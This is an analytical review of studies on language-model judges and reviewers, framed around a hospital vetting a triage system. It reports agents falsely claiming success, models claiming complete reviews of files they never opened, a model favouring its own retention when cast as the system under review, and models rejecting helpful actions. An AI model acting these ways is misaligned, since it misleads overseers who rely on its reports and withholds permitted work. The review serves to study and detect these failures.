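GPT-5's scores still carried information about quality, correlating at 0.62 with the average human score. Llama's correlation was −0.01 and Qwen's was 0.13, neither distinguishable from zero. Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones. The gap was 0.87 points for GPT-5, 0.09 for Qwen and −0.03 for Llama.

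GPT-5 could also list many problems and still give a high score. Its reviews raised a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 for human reviewers, and covered 46% of the human reviewers' most serious concerns. Yet it gave rejected papers an average score of 6.4. The hospital therefore shouldn't treat a long list of problems as evidence that a model is strict.

Human scores aren't a perfect standard, since reviewers disagree and conferences can accept only some of the papers they receive. A high average alone could mean that a 7 from a model means something different from a 7 from a reviewer. The scores from Llama and Qwen are harder to defend because they barely differ between accepted and rejected papers.

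### Pressure in the file and the instructions

Even when no user is present, the wording of the triage file may show that the launch team wants a release, and a model may defer to that wording much as it would to an eager manager.

Agents sometimes announce success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the software they were using. In one set of tasks, agents designed to signal when they had finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Judges treated the confident closing message as evidence that the work was complete.

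Sun and colleagues tested how much judges relied on the agent's text. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions while keeping the screenshots changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing the number or selection of screenshots changed 5% to 7%, about as many as rerunning the same prompt with some randomness. They conclude that judges rely on the agent's own account of what it did, and that this is why confident false claims mislead them.

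That is plausible, but accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points without the text, so judges also got useful information from it. The agent's account also can't fully explain the leniency, because Andrade and colleagues' judges approved many failures without seeing the agents' reasoning, although the list of actions could end with a command declaring the task complete.

Investors face similar salesmanship in pitch decks. *DealsFlow* (Tang, Carson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model scores a start-up in six categories. Software caps the scores for factual categories that lack outside evidence. The model then looks for contradictions in a second, sceptical pass, and the software accepts only revisions that lower a score.

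On 142 investments at least three years old, the system's scores correlated somewhat better with later value (0.45) than those of a model working without these limits (0.38). Most of the gain came from the sceptical pass, but Tang and colleagues didn't test whether an ordinary second review would have done as well. Both correlations may be too high, because the system had access to web pages published after the original investment decision. The hospital could still easily try a second pass, provided it also checks how many good files the model then rejects.

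The instructions can also imply a desired result. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested three judges by telling them about possible consequences of their verdicts, such as retraining or decommissioning. The judges became more lenient or didn't change in 58 of 72 combinations of judge, dataset, consequence and type of response. That count includes cases with no change, so it overstates how often the judges became more lenient.

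Consequences shouldn't affect whether a judge calls a response unsafe, but they can affect the release decision at the hospital. If a delay would harm patients, release requires less confidence. Embarrassment to the launch team doesn't lower that requirement, so the testers should keep information about harm to patients and remove information about harm to the team.

Cues can also push judges towards rejection. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), researchers took verdicts that judges had got right and added a cue pointing the other way. On four of five datasets, claims that an agent had done badly overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than claims that it had done well, with rates of 61% and 34% on one of them. On the fifth, which had the highest share of successful work, claims that the agent had done badly overturned 21% and claims that it had done well overturned 36%.

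This is consistent with the finding that judges approve too much. A lenient judge correctly rejects mainly the most obvious failures, and those rejections may be hard to reverse. Its correct approvals probably include more borderline cases, which a negative remark can reverse more easily. A model that readily approves bad work may still reject good work after one discouraging sentence.

### Examples that teach a judge to say yes

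Developers often put a few worked examples in a judge's instructions to show the expected format. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the verdicts in those examples affect the judge's own verdicts. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether another model's answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. They gave it the same 200 answers from each of two datasets every time and changed only the four examples in its instructions.

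| Examples marked "yes" | Answers accepted, first dataset | Answers accepted, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of four (two different sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three of four | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdict on the same answers | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three positive examples raised acceptance 20 to 30 percentage points above the human rate, but three negative examples barely changed it. In the first dataset, the judge with mostly positive examples made 66 wrong acceptances and only 7 wrong rejections.

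Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so positive examples strengthen that tendency while negative ones must first cancel it. Their own results offer little support for this explanation. With balanced examples, the judge accepted about as many answers as people did, and its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were nearly equal in number. The asymmetry between positive and negative examples may be real, but the reason for it is uncertain.

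The study also tested only one set of mostly positive examples, which had a different mix of question types from the others. However, a test with single examples showed an effect in the same direction. When the example ended in "yes" rather than "no", measured accuracy was 5 points higher in one dataset and 7 points higher in the other. Larger judges may be less easily influenced, and more extreme sets of negative examples might lower acceptance.

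Jain and colleagues gave their judges instructions that included a worked example of a comment marked "valid" and attributed the comments to a teaching assistant. Both could have encouraged approval. If the example had only about as much effect as in the single-example test, it would explain little of the judges' failure to catch three-quarters of the invalid comments, but that test used different judges and a different task.

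The hospital could make this mistake without anyone intending to influence the model. If it keeps tidy files only for projects that went ahead, a developer looking for examples will mostly find approvals. The developer should include equal numbers of approvals and rejections, and repeat the test with several sets of examples. Otherwise a high approval rate might come from the examples rather than the model's tendencies.

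### Triggers and origins

A model that approves work when no user is present may still do so because it learned to please people. If human raters preferred agreeable answers during post-training, the model may have learned to approve things in general. It would then approve a bad triage file during an automated review for the same reason that it flatters a manager. Removing the manager would remove one trigger for the behaviour but wouldn't show how the model learned it.

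All four controls (neutral wording, reversed stances, a different owner and no user) test what in the prompt triggers approval, not which part of training created the tendency. If approval stays high without a user, the user's opinion isn't needed to trigger it. But the model could have learned that response from human approval, from ordinary text full of positive reviews, or from examples of helpful assistants carrying out requests.

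This objection is sound, but the two failures are still different. Wherever the residual approval comes from, the hospital can't fix it by deleting the manager's remarks. A developer who wants to prevent the problem does need to know where it began, and recent studies of training contradict the simple explanation that raters taught models to be sycophantic.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B) after each stage of training, using SycEval's factual rebuttals, the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, and ELEPHANT's tests of social sycophancy. The table shows averages across the three models.

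| Test | After pretraining | After training on example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer (SycEval) | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Matches the user's opinion (Perez and colleagues) | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the finished models' sycophancy was present before preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. OLMo 3's largest rise in opinion matching, 11.7 points, came during a final training stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

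Yang and colleagues point out a gap in this evidence. Advanced commercial models, already trained on preferences, wrote many of the example answers. The open models may therefore have learned to please raters indirectly, by copying those models. The three models are also small, and ELEPHANT's measures of tone include behaviour that may not depend on what the user wants.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave up a correct multiple-choice answer after the user objected. The rate rose from 12% before preference training to 32% after it. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points on SycEval at the same stage of the same model's training, so which stage appears to cause sycophancy depends on the test.

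Even this increase didn't require raters who liked flattery. In about half of the preference data, the preferred answers all came from a large Qwen model and the rejected answers from a much smaller one. The large model gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, but the data contained almost no examples of anyone objecting to a fact. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on that half alone, the rate reached 35%, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. OLMo apparently picked up the large model's habit from answers about other things.

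Yao and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy began at different stages of training. In five families of open models, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable source's. The base models rarely gave way to a bare "Are you sure?", but every later version did so more often. Yang and colleagues found that base models often gave way too, but the rebuttals in their study could include reasons and citations.

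None of these studies measured how much models approve when no user is present. Someone could do so by running the same automated review on each training stage of an open model and counting the unjustified approvals. Base models follow instructions poorly, so comparing the probabilities of "approve" and "reject" would be safer than relying on written verdicts. A sharp rise in unjustified approval after preference training would suggest that this stage contributes to the problem, though Blank and colleagues show that the cause needn't be a tendency to please anyone. If the base model already favoured approval just as strongly, the bias probably didn't come from pleasing raters.

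## Is the remaining approval poor discernment or a low threshold for yes?

A model that approves a bad triage file with no user present may have failed to detect the gaps in it, or it may have detected them and approved the file anyway because it requires too little evidence for a yes. The hospital can't tell which from the false approval rate alone, because that rate is measured only on bad files. It also has to measure how often the model approves good ones.

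Both poor discernment and a low threshold for yes occur, but a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain them. One test of open models used a fixed rule to compute the correct answers. Of the 21 models with a well-measured threshold, 18 answered yes less often than the rule warranted. The typical model still approved 15% of harmful actions.

### Two reviewers with the same false approval rate

Signal detection theory splits a verdict into two steps. The reviewer forms an impression of how strong the case for release is, then says yes if that impression exceeds a cut-off. Impressions vary from file to file, so good files and bad files produce two overlapping bell curves. Discernment is the distance between the peaks, measured in standard deviations. The approval threshold is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

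Let *G* be the share of good files the model approves and *B* the share of bad files it approves, which is the false approval rate. Let *z* convert a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*G*) − *z*(*B*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*G*) + *z*(*B*)]

Discernment is *d*′, which is zero when the model approves good and bad files equally often. The threshold is *c*, which is positive when the model is biased against approving and negative when it is biased toward approving.

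| Invented reviewer | Good files approved | Bad files approved | Discernment (*d*′) | Threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | +0.26 |
| Model F | 98% | 30% | 2.58 | −0.76 |

A test on bad files alone would give these two models the same score. Suppose the hospital makes each one stricter until it approves only 10% of bad files. Model F would still approve 90% of good files, so a higher threshold fixes most of its problem. Model E would approve only 22% of good files, because it can barely tell good files from bad ones.

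A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes *z* infinite, so researchers usually add half an approval to the count and one file to the total. With that correction, Qwen3-VL-30B, a lenient judge of computer tasks in the previous section, had better discernment than the strict GPT-5.2 (about 2.6 versus 2.0), even though it approved seven times as many failures.

The formulas assume that both bell curves have the same width and that *d*′ doesn't change when the cut-off moves. The second assumption doesn't hold for every setting that moves the cut-off. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature changes only the cut-off on factual questions and found that it also changed discernment.

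### A test with computed answers

The value of *c* from an ordinary benchmark depends on which good and bad examples its makers included, so it isn't comparable across benchmarks. *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, by Sixun Dong and colleagues, addresses this with a test called FLIPACT, in which a rule computes how strongly the evidence favours each answer. Every question describes a physical problem and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise.

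The problem has a state *v*, the number of steps above or below normal. The tool has a direction *δ* (+1 or −1) and a strength *μ* from 1 to 3. The evidence score is how much closer to normal the tool leaves things:

Δ*U* = |*v*| − |*v* + *δμ*|

The correct answer is yes only when the score is above zero. Dong and colleagues arranged many of the questions in groups of four like this one:

| State of the room | Humidifier (adds 2 steps of moisture) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3 steps) |
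|---|---|---|
| Very dry (2 steps below normal) | Yes, +2 | No, −3 |
| Dangerously wet (3 steps above normal) | No, −2 | Yes, +3 |

A model that has learned what a humidifier does but doesn't account for the state of the room will get half of these questions wrong. Other questions use a tool that overcorrects. For example, an ice bath cools a slightly hot person by two steps and leaves them one step too cold, so the score is 0 and the answer is no.

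Language models classified the tools, and the rule did the rest. The main set has 1,880 questions, half with the answer yes, on subjects such as temperature, moisture and electrical power. For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to the rate of yes answers:

*P*(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(Δ*U* − *τ*)))

The slope *a* measures discernment, because a steep curve means the answers change sharply with the evidence. The threshold *τ* is the score at which the curve reaches 50%. A positive *τ* means the model answers yes less often than it should under the rule.

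The study covered 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Of the 39 that ran without step-by-step reasoning, 21 had thresholds that could be estimated precisely, and 18 of those were positive. Size didn't determine the threshold, since two releases of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10.

| Kind of action | Correct answer | Median rate of yes, 21 models |
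|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Yes | 47% |
| Slight overshoot | No | 40% |
| Harmful | No | 15% |
| Would help, but a needed supply is missing | No | 29% |
| The same action with the supply present | Yes | 66% |

The typical model rejected more than half of the helpful actions, which is why the thresholds were positive. Yet it approved slight overshoots almost as often as helpful actions. The models responded to the direction of the evidence but not to its size, and none approved reliably more often at a score of +3 than at +1. A hospital reviewer with this habit might notice that safeguards are moving in the right direction but not whether they go far enough.

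The questions with a missing supply most resemble the hospital's problem, since the triage system also depends on something that isn't there yet. The median model approved 29% of them. A reluctant reviewer can therefore still give unjustified approvals, and making it more reluctant would lead it to withhold even more justified ones.

The signs of *τ* are more reliable than its exact values. In 9 of the 21 models, the rate of yes never reached 50%, so only the fitted curve crosses that level. Poor discernment also inflates *τ*, which is roughly proportional to *c* divided by *d*′. For each of five rewordings of the question, the threshold stayed positive in at least 15 of the 16 models that answered them.

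A model's threshold on FLIPACT (*c*) is also a poor predictor of its threshold elsewhere. The correlation was near zero on three of four other tests of when to act. Discernment was more consistent across tests, correlating at 0.67 to 0.70 on three of the four. The hospital therefore has to measure the threshold on triage files rather than take it from a benchmark.

### When "no" means go ahead

If "yes" always means going ahead, a high threshold for acting can't be told apart from a bias toward the word "no". Dong and colleagues separated the two by asking 16 models each question in three reversed forms, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means going ahead. They then recoded the answers so that every rate measured willingness to act.

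A real threshold *t* makes a model reluctant under both forms. A preference *b* for "no" makes it look reluctant under the original form and eager under the reversed one. So

original *τ* = *t* + *b*

reversed *τ* = *t* − *b*

Half the sum of the two thresholds gives *t*, and half the difference gives *b*.

| Model | Original *τ* | Reversed *τ* | Real threshold (*t*) | Preference for "no" (*b*) |
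|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +2.50 | +3.10 | +2.80 | −0.30 |

Gemma tends not to act, however the question is worded, while Qwen mostly answers "no". A reviewer like Qwen would seem strict if asked "Is the triage system ready?", but it would probably also answer "no" to "Is there any reason to hold it back?" and so approve the release.

In three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, nearly all the apparent caution came from a preference for one answer word. The other twelve models were still cautious after accounting for that preference, although the reversed questions gave noisier results and some of the fits were poor. Dong and colleagues also tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text and so has no answer word to prefer. Its threshold was +1.35, so a model can be cautious without such a preference.

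### Is there a general lean towards yes?

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question asserts, an effect that researchers put at around 10%. Braun, in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the same tendency with questions about legal texts. A neutral version might ask whether a clause was valid or void, while a yes-or-no version would ask only whether it was valid. In English, switching to the yes-or-no version increased the number of answers rejecting the statement in all five models, by 31% to 203%. The switch had no consistent effect in German or Polish.

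The counts don't support Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. Braun bases this conclusion on the fact that "no" also seemed to increase when the question became "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to 1,390 of the 3,394 disagreement questions, which Braun compares with the 479 times it rejected the statement in the neutral version. But answering "no" to a disagreement question means accepting the statement, so the 1,390 should be compared with the 2,915 times the model accepted it in the neutral version. The model therefore rejected the statement more often under both wordings than in the neutral version.

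Pairing the questions, as FLIPACT does, leads to the same conclusion. A consistent model says "no" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so its two rates of "no" should add up to 100%. In the English data they add up to 102% for GPT-4o and only 70% to 80% for the other four models, which if anything is a lean towards "yes". Apart from that, the models tended to reject the statement, which is the opposite of what agreeable survey respondents do. Some of this tendency may be an artefact, because the neutral version always listed the accepting answer first.

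Other studies disagree about whether models favour "yes" or "no". *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "no" in every model it tested on yes-or-no questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no". *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) traced part of the negative lean to models' tendency to say "no" when they lacked the knowledge to answer. Supplying relevant context or allowing "I don't know" generally reduced this lean.

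Some newer models favour a positive verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten commercial models whether they approved or opposed a course of action in moral dilemmas. One version replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, and independently varied the labels, their order and the direction of the question. GPT-5.6 Luna chose a course of action 42 percentage points more often when it was the affirmative answer to the question than when it was the negative one.

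Luna showed almost no bias in the ordinary yes-or-no format, presumably because its tendency to avoid the word "yes" cancelled its tendency to affirm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning strongly favoured the word "no" but had almost no preference between verdicts. Testing with reversed yes-or-no questions would therefore have shown a bias in Sonnet 4.5 but not in Luna.

The dilemmas have no correct answers, so Huang couldn't say whether any of the affirmations were unjustified. The results are still evidence against a universal approval bias, because the direction of the lean depends on the model, the language and the format, just as the average neutral rate of yes earlier depended on the wording. A developer therefore can't correct for the lean by subtracting a single figure. The hospital could avoid the answer word by letting the model state its decision in its own words and having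 a second model record it. When Huang did this, recording models from two families agreed 99.3% of the time.

### Moving the threshold

Poor discernment and a badly placed threshold need different fixes. Dong and colleagues pushed the internal activity of Qwen3-8B towards "yes" and trained the model to imitate the result. Its threshold for yes on unseen questions fell from +2.33 to −2.11, but its accuracy rose only from 60% to 64%. Training it on the correct answers instead more than doubled its discernment and raised its accuracy to 78%, though the gain in discernment didn't carry over reliably to other tests.

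Steering a model in the wrong direction makes it less accurate. On five other tests, when they steered five models towards acting, accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 model-test combinations. When they used fifty labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength, it fell in only one. Before changing a reviewer's threshold, the hospital should have experts label a few dozen triage files to find out whether to raise or lower it.

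How a file is presented can also make a model stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Some recommendations broke one requirement, and the models could always see the review that revealed this. The researchers added accounts of how the recommendation had been checked, ranging from a short summary to eight steps that included a false claim to have verified the broken requirement.

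The false claims rarely misled the models, which rejected 99% to 100% of the bad recommendations and identified the real fault in 98% of those rejections. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of good recommendations that the most affected model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The two Claude Opus models barely changed. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise as a shift in threshold. That is plausible, but a model that rejects nearly everything produces too few approvals to show whether its discernment has also fallen.

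Many of the wrong rejections occurred because the reviews in one condition didn't say which restaurant they described. The models often gave this as their reason for refusing. Labelling each review with its restaurant greatly reduced the wrong rejections but didn't eliminate them. The triage file should likewise state which safeguard and software version each test result belongs to.

### Ranking well and deciding badly

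A forced choice between two proposals measures discernment without an approval threshold, because a model that would approve both still has to pick one. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used this method on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each model read anonymous summaries of two projects and predicted which would raise more. It compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons.

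The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered 79% of the pairs correctly, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking. Three MBA-trained investors and a panel of 346 managers achieved correlations between 0.04 and 0.45. With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The outcome was money raised, which measures backers' enthusiasm better than a project's soundness.

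An investor can rank projects well without knowing how many deserve funding. The hospital could still use the method to diagnose a model by showing it one ready file and one unready file and asking which is safer to release. By the formulas above, Model F would choose correctly about 97% of the time and Model E about 64%. A model that picks the right file almost every time but approves both when it sees them separately has too low a threshold for approval.

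Medical triage is a real example of good ranking with poor decisions. In an earlier stress test, the consumer service ChatGPT Health sent only 48% of emergency cases to an emergency department, along with about 10% of non-emergencies. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave the same written cases to several models. They asked, in separate conversations, how likely it was that the patient needed emergency care and what the patient should do.

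The models' probabilities ranked the cases well. Given one emergency and one non-emergency, the models rated the emergency as more likely to need urgent care 95% to 99% of the time. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, was within this range. On a wider set that counted borderline cases as emergencies, the range was 88% to 94%.

The models' recommendations depended heavily on how they weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals.

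A lower threshold for referral can't be the whole explanation, because it should have raised both rates. The deployed service's decisions imply a *d*′ of about 1.2, which corresponds to ordering only 81% of pairs correctly, so some discernment seems to be lost between the estimate and the decision. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap, and they couldn't examine the service's hidden instructions. The hospital should ask its reviewer, in separate conversations, for a verdict and a probability of failure, and check whether the two agree.

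### What the errors cost

Whether a threshold for "yes" is too low depends on the consequences of wrongly saying yes and of wrongly saying no. A low threshold is cautious when deciding whether to refer a patient in triage, but risky when deciding whether to release software.

The first section's rule for release also applies to *q*, the probability that the triage system fails seriously after release. Let *benefit* be what patients gain if the hospital releases a system that works instead of holding it back, and *harm* what they lose if it releases one that fails. The model should approve only when

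*q* < benefit / (benefit + harm)

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the limit is 10%. The same reasoning gives the referral threshold in Yamin and colleagues' study. Missing an emergency counts ten times as much as an unnecessary referral, so anyone with more than a one-in-eleven chance of an emergency should be referred.

Even a model that is reluctant to approve can be too lenient when a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong rejection. A reviewer with FLIPACT's median rates approves 47% of good files and 15% of bad ones. If half the files are bad, it approves about three good files for every bad one. If a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, the hospital would do better to reject every file than to follow that reviewer, although FLIPACT classes it as conservative.

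For bell curves of equal width, the best threshold is

*c* = ln[(harm × share of bad files) / (benefit × share of good files)] / *d*′

If approving a bad file does nine times as much harm as approving a good one does good, and half the files are bad, Model F's best threshold is +0.85, where it approves 67% of good files and under 2% of bad ones. Model E's best threshold is +4.2, where it rejects almost every file, because it distinguishes good files from bad ones too poorly for its approvals to do more good than harm at any threshold.

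The simplest way to set the threshold is to state in the prompt how much weight to give each kind of error, but models follow this instruction unevenly. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on tracked the requested weights closely over most of the range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted. Alternatively, the hospital can ask only for a probability and apply its own cut-off. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off that works best on cases local experts have reviewed.

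### Evidence the model never read

A model can't weigh a failed test if it never opens the report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on file-review tasks and checked the records to see which files they had opened. One task was to decide whether to release a payments service. All the files fit within each model's context window, and nothing in the prompts indicated a preferred result.

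In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one required file entirely unread. Even a single line found only in that file was enough to count as reading it. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the model claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

The files contained planted defects. Models reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% when they hadn't. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that had at least touched every file.

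Smyth and colleagues counted reported defects, not approvals, but a hypothetical example shows the effect on approvals. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of good files, but only 5% of bad files when it has read the damning report in them. If it skips that report in 40% of bad files and treats those files as good, its false approval rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 90%, or 39%. Raising the approval threshold would be a poor remedy, because the reviewer can't tell a bad file with an unread report from a good one.

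Requiring six of the models to delegate parts of the review to copies of themselves generally increased the number of files read, but in most of the reviews that stayed incomplete, the models still hid that they hadn't read everything. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so simpler reviews may go better. The hospital can check the access log and disregard any approval from a model that didn't open the reports on accuracy for children and the network fallback.

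### Correcting for known error rates

Once experts have labelled some files, the hospital knows roughly how often the model approves good ones (*G*) and bad ones (*B*). It can then estimate how many files in a larger batch deserve approval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians developed for imperfect medical tests. In the notation used here, it is

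share that deserves approval = (share approved − *B*) / (*G* − *B*)

Suppose the model approves 90% of good files and 30% of bad ones. If it approves 66% of a batch, the corrected share of good files is (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 60%. If it approves 30%, the corrected share is zero, because the model would approve 30% of a batch with no good files.

The correction works even if good files are rarer in the new batch than among the labelled ones, provided the model's error rates on each kind stay the same. It becomes unreliable when discernment is poor. It multiplies any error in the measured approval rate by five for Model E, where *G* − *B* is only 0.2, and by about 1.5 for Model F. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with the error rates in the example and a model that approves 30% of a very large batch, it takes about 200 labelled files to narrow the 95% confidence interval to 10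 percentage points.

The chance that an approval is right also depends on the share of files in the batch that are ready. If 60 of 100 files are ready, the model in the example approves 54 good files and 12 bad ones, so 82% of its approvals are right. If only 20 are ready, it approves 18 good files and 24 bad ones, so 43% of its approvals are right.

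## Do models favour some proposals because of what they are or who made them?

A model that approves bad files with no user present may approve some kinds more often than others. It may be partial, meaning it favours certain proposals because of what they propose or who made them. Suppose the hospital's reviewer approves 80% of bad plans for AI software and 30% of equally bad plans for a new paper form. With equal numbers of each, its overall false approval rate is 55%, which is too low for the software plans and too high for the paper form plans.

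The hospital can test for partiality by changing a proposal's type or author while keeping its merits fixed, as it earlier swapped the user's plan for a colleague's. The model is partial if its approval changes, and lenient towards everything if its approval stays high.

Researchers have reported that models favour AI proposals, machine-written papers and their own work, but in most of these comparisons the items may have differed in quality. The largest effect came from casting a model as one of the systems under review. Given the same performance figures, Grok 4 Fast recommended keeping the current system 77% of the time when cast as that system, and almost never when cast as its replacement.

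### How leniency can look like favouritism

In a study of peer review at the ICLR conference, Sharma and colleagues found that reviewers who wrote with AI help were more lenient than other reviewers towards weak papers in general. These reviewers gave ordinary papers 0.25 points more than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points more. The extra 0.38 points seems to reflect this leniency rather than favour towards AI-assisted papers, because those papers were more often weak and the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for quality.

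The hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose its reviewer approves 90% of good plans and 50% of bad ones, whoever wrote them. Engineers write 100 plans, 80 of them good, and a language model writes 100, 40 of them good. The reviewer approves 82 of the engineers' plans, 2 more than the number of good ones, and 66 of the model's, 26 more than the number of good ones. Because the second excess is 24 percentage points larger, the reviewer appears to favour the model's plans, although the author's identity has no effect on its verdicts.

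A tester can change the author's name and keep the text identical, so the two versions are equally sound. Changing the type of proposal is harder, because a plan for AI software has to differ in content from a plan for a paper form. The tester then needs separate evidence that the two plans are equally sound.

When the authors and judges are both models, the tester can also keep the answer fixed and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures self-preference in medical answers this way:

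bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If a model ranks its own answer first and the other judges rank it third on average, the bias is 2. All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality doesn't affect the difference. Ranking also removes the effect of general leniency, because a judge can't put every answer first. The other judges may still be biased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so a panel of models from one developer would be a poor neutral baseline.

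### Papers written by a machine

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference with 100 human papers and 100 papers that DeepSeek models had written on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1 played the reviewers, accepting 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human ones.

The average scores were much closer, at 6.21 and 5.94 out of 10. The cut-off for acceptance, 6, fell between them, so a small difference in scores changed many decisions. In a smaller test, versions of GPT-4o and Gemini also scored the machine-written papers slightly higher.

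Li and colleagues checked whether the machine-written papers were better by having two people each judge the 15 pairs in which the model reviewers had most strongly preferred the machine's paper. The two judges didn't know who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the machine's in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

That is 17 judgements against 10. If the judges had no overall preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. So the check doesn't establish that the human papers were better, but people clearly didn't share the models' strong preference for the machine's papers.

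Choosing the most extreme pairs also exaggerates the disagreement, because any noisy reviewer's largest score gaps partly reflect luck, and a second reviewer will usually find smaller ones. Three of the 13 annotators co-wrote the study. On the other hand, Li and colleagues had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers, which probably made those papers look worse.

A more serious problem is that the machine-written papers reported experiments that nobody had run. The system had predicted the results to save time and money. By ordinary scientific standards, all of those papers deserved rejection, but a reviewer who saw only the text couldn't have known that. The 78% acceptance rate therefore shows how easily plausible results can win approval, and it is weaker evidence that reviewers favour machine authors. The hospital's reviewer would face the same problem if the triage file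 contained invented test results.

Li and colleagues also had a model rephrase human-written papers without changing their content, which is a fairer comparison. After the model polished 40% of the text, the average score of a group of papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This increase is nearly as large as the original gap between human-written and machine-written papers, so style could explain much of that gap. Some of the increase may be deserved, if the polished papers were easier to follow.

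Human-written papers whose abstracts used more words such as "risk", "bias" and "limitation" tended to get lower scores. Li and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to critical statements, but papers on those subjects may differ in other ways. The hospital could test for this aversion by describing the missing network fallback once as "a serious unresolved risk" and once as "the next planned improvement".

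### When a model judges its own work

Coding agents greatly overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, separate agents running the same model estimated the probability of success. One saw only the task and the existing code, another reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), and a third was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

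| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after it | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Agents estimating before the work had less information than those estimating after it, but they distinguished successes from failures slightly better for all three models, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Given one task that succeeded and one that failed, they ranked the pair correctly 53% to 64% of the time, compared with 51% to 58% for estimates made after the work and 50% for guessing.

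Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and distracts it from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the right setting would be hard to identify. Another agent estimated 82% after seeing a tidy patch, which failed. A well-organised triage file might similarly reassure a hospital reviewer, which is another reason to ask it what a safe release requires before showing it the file.

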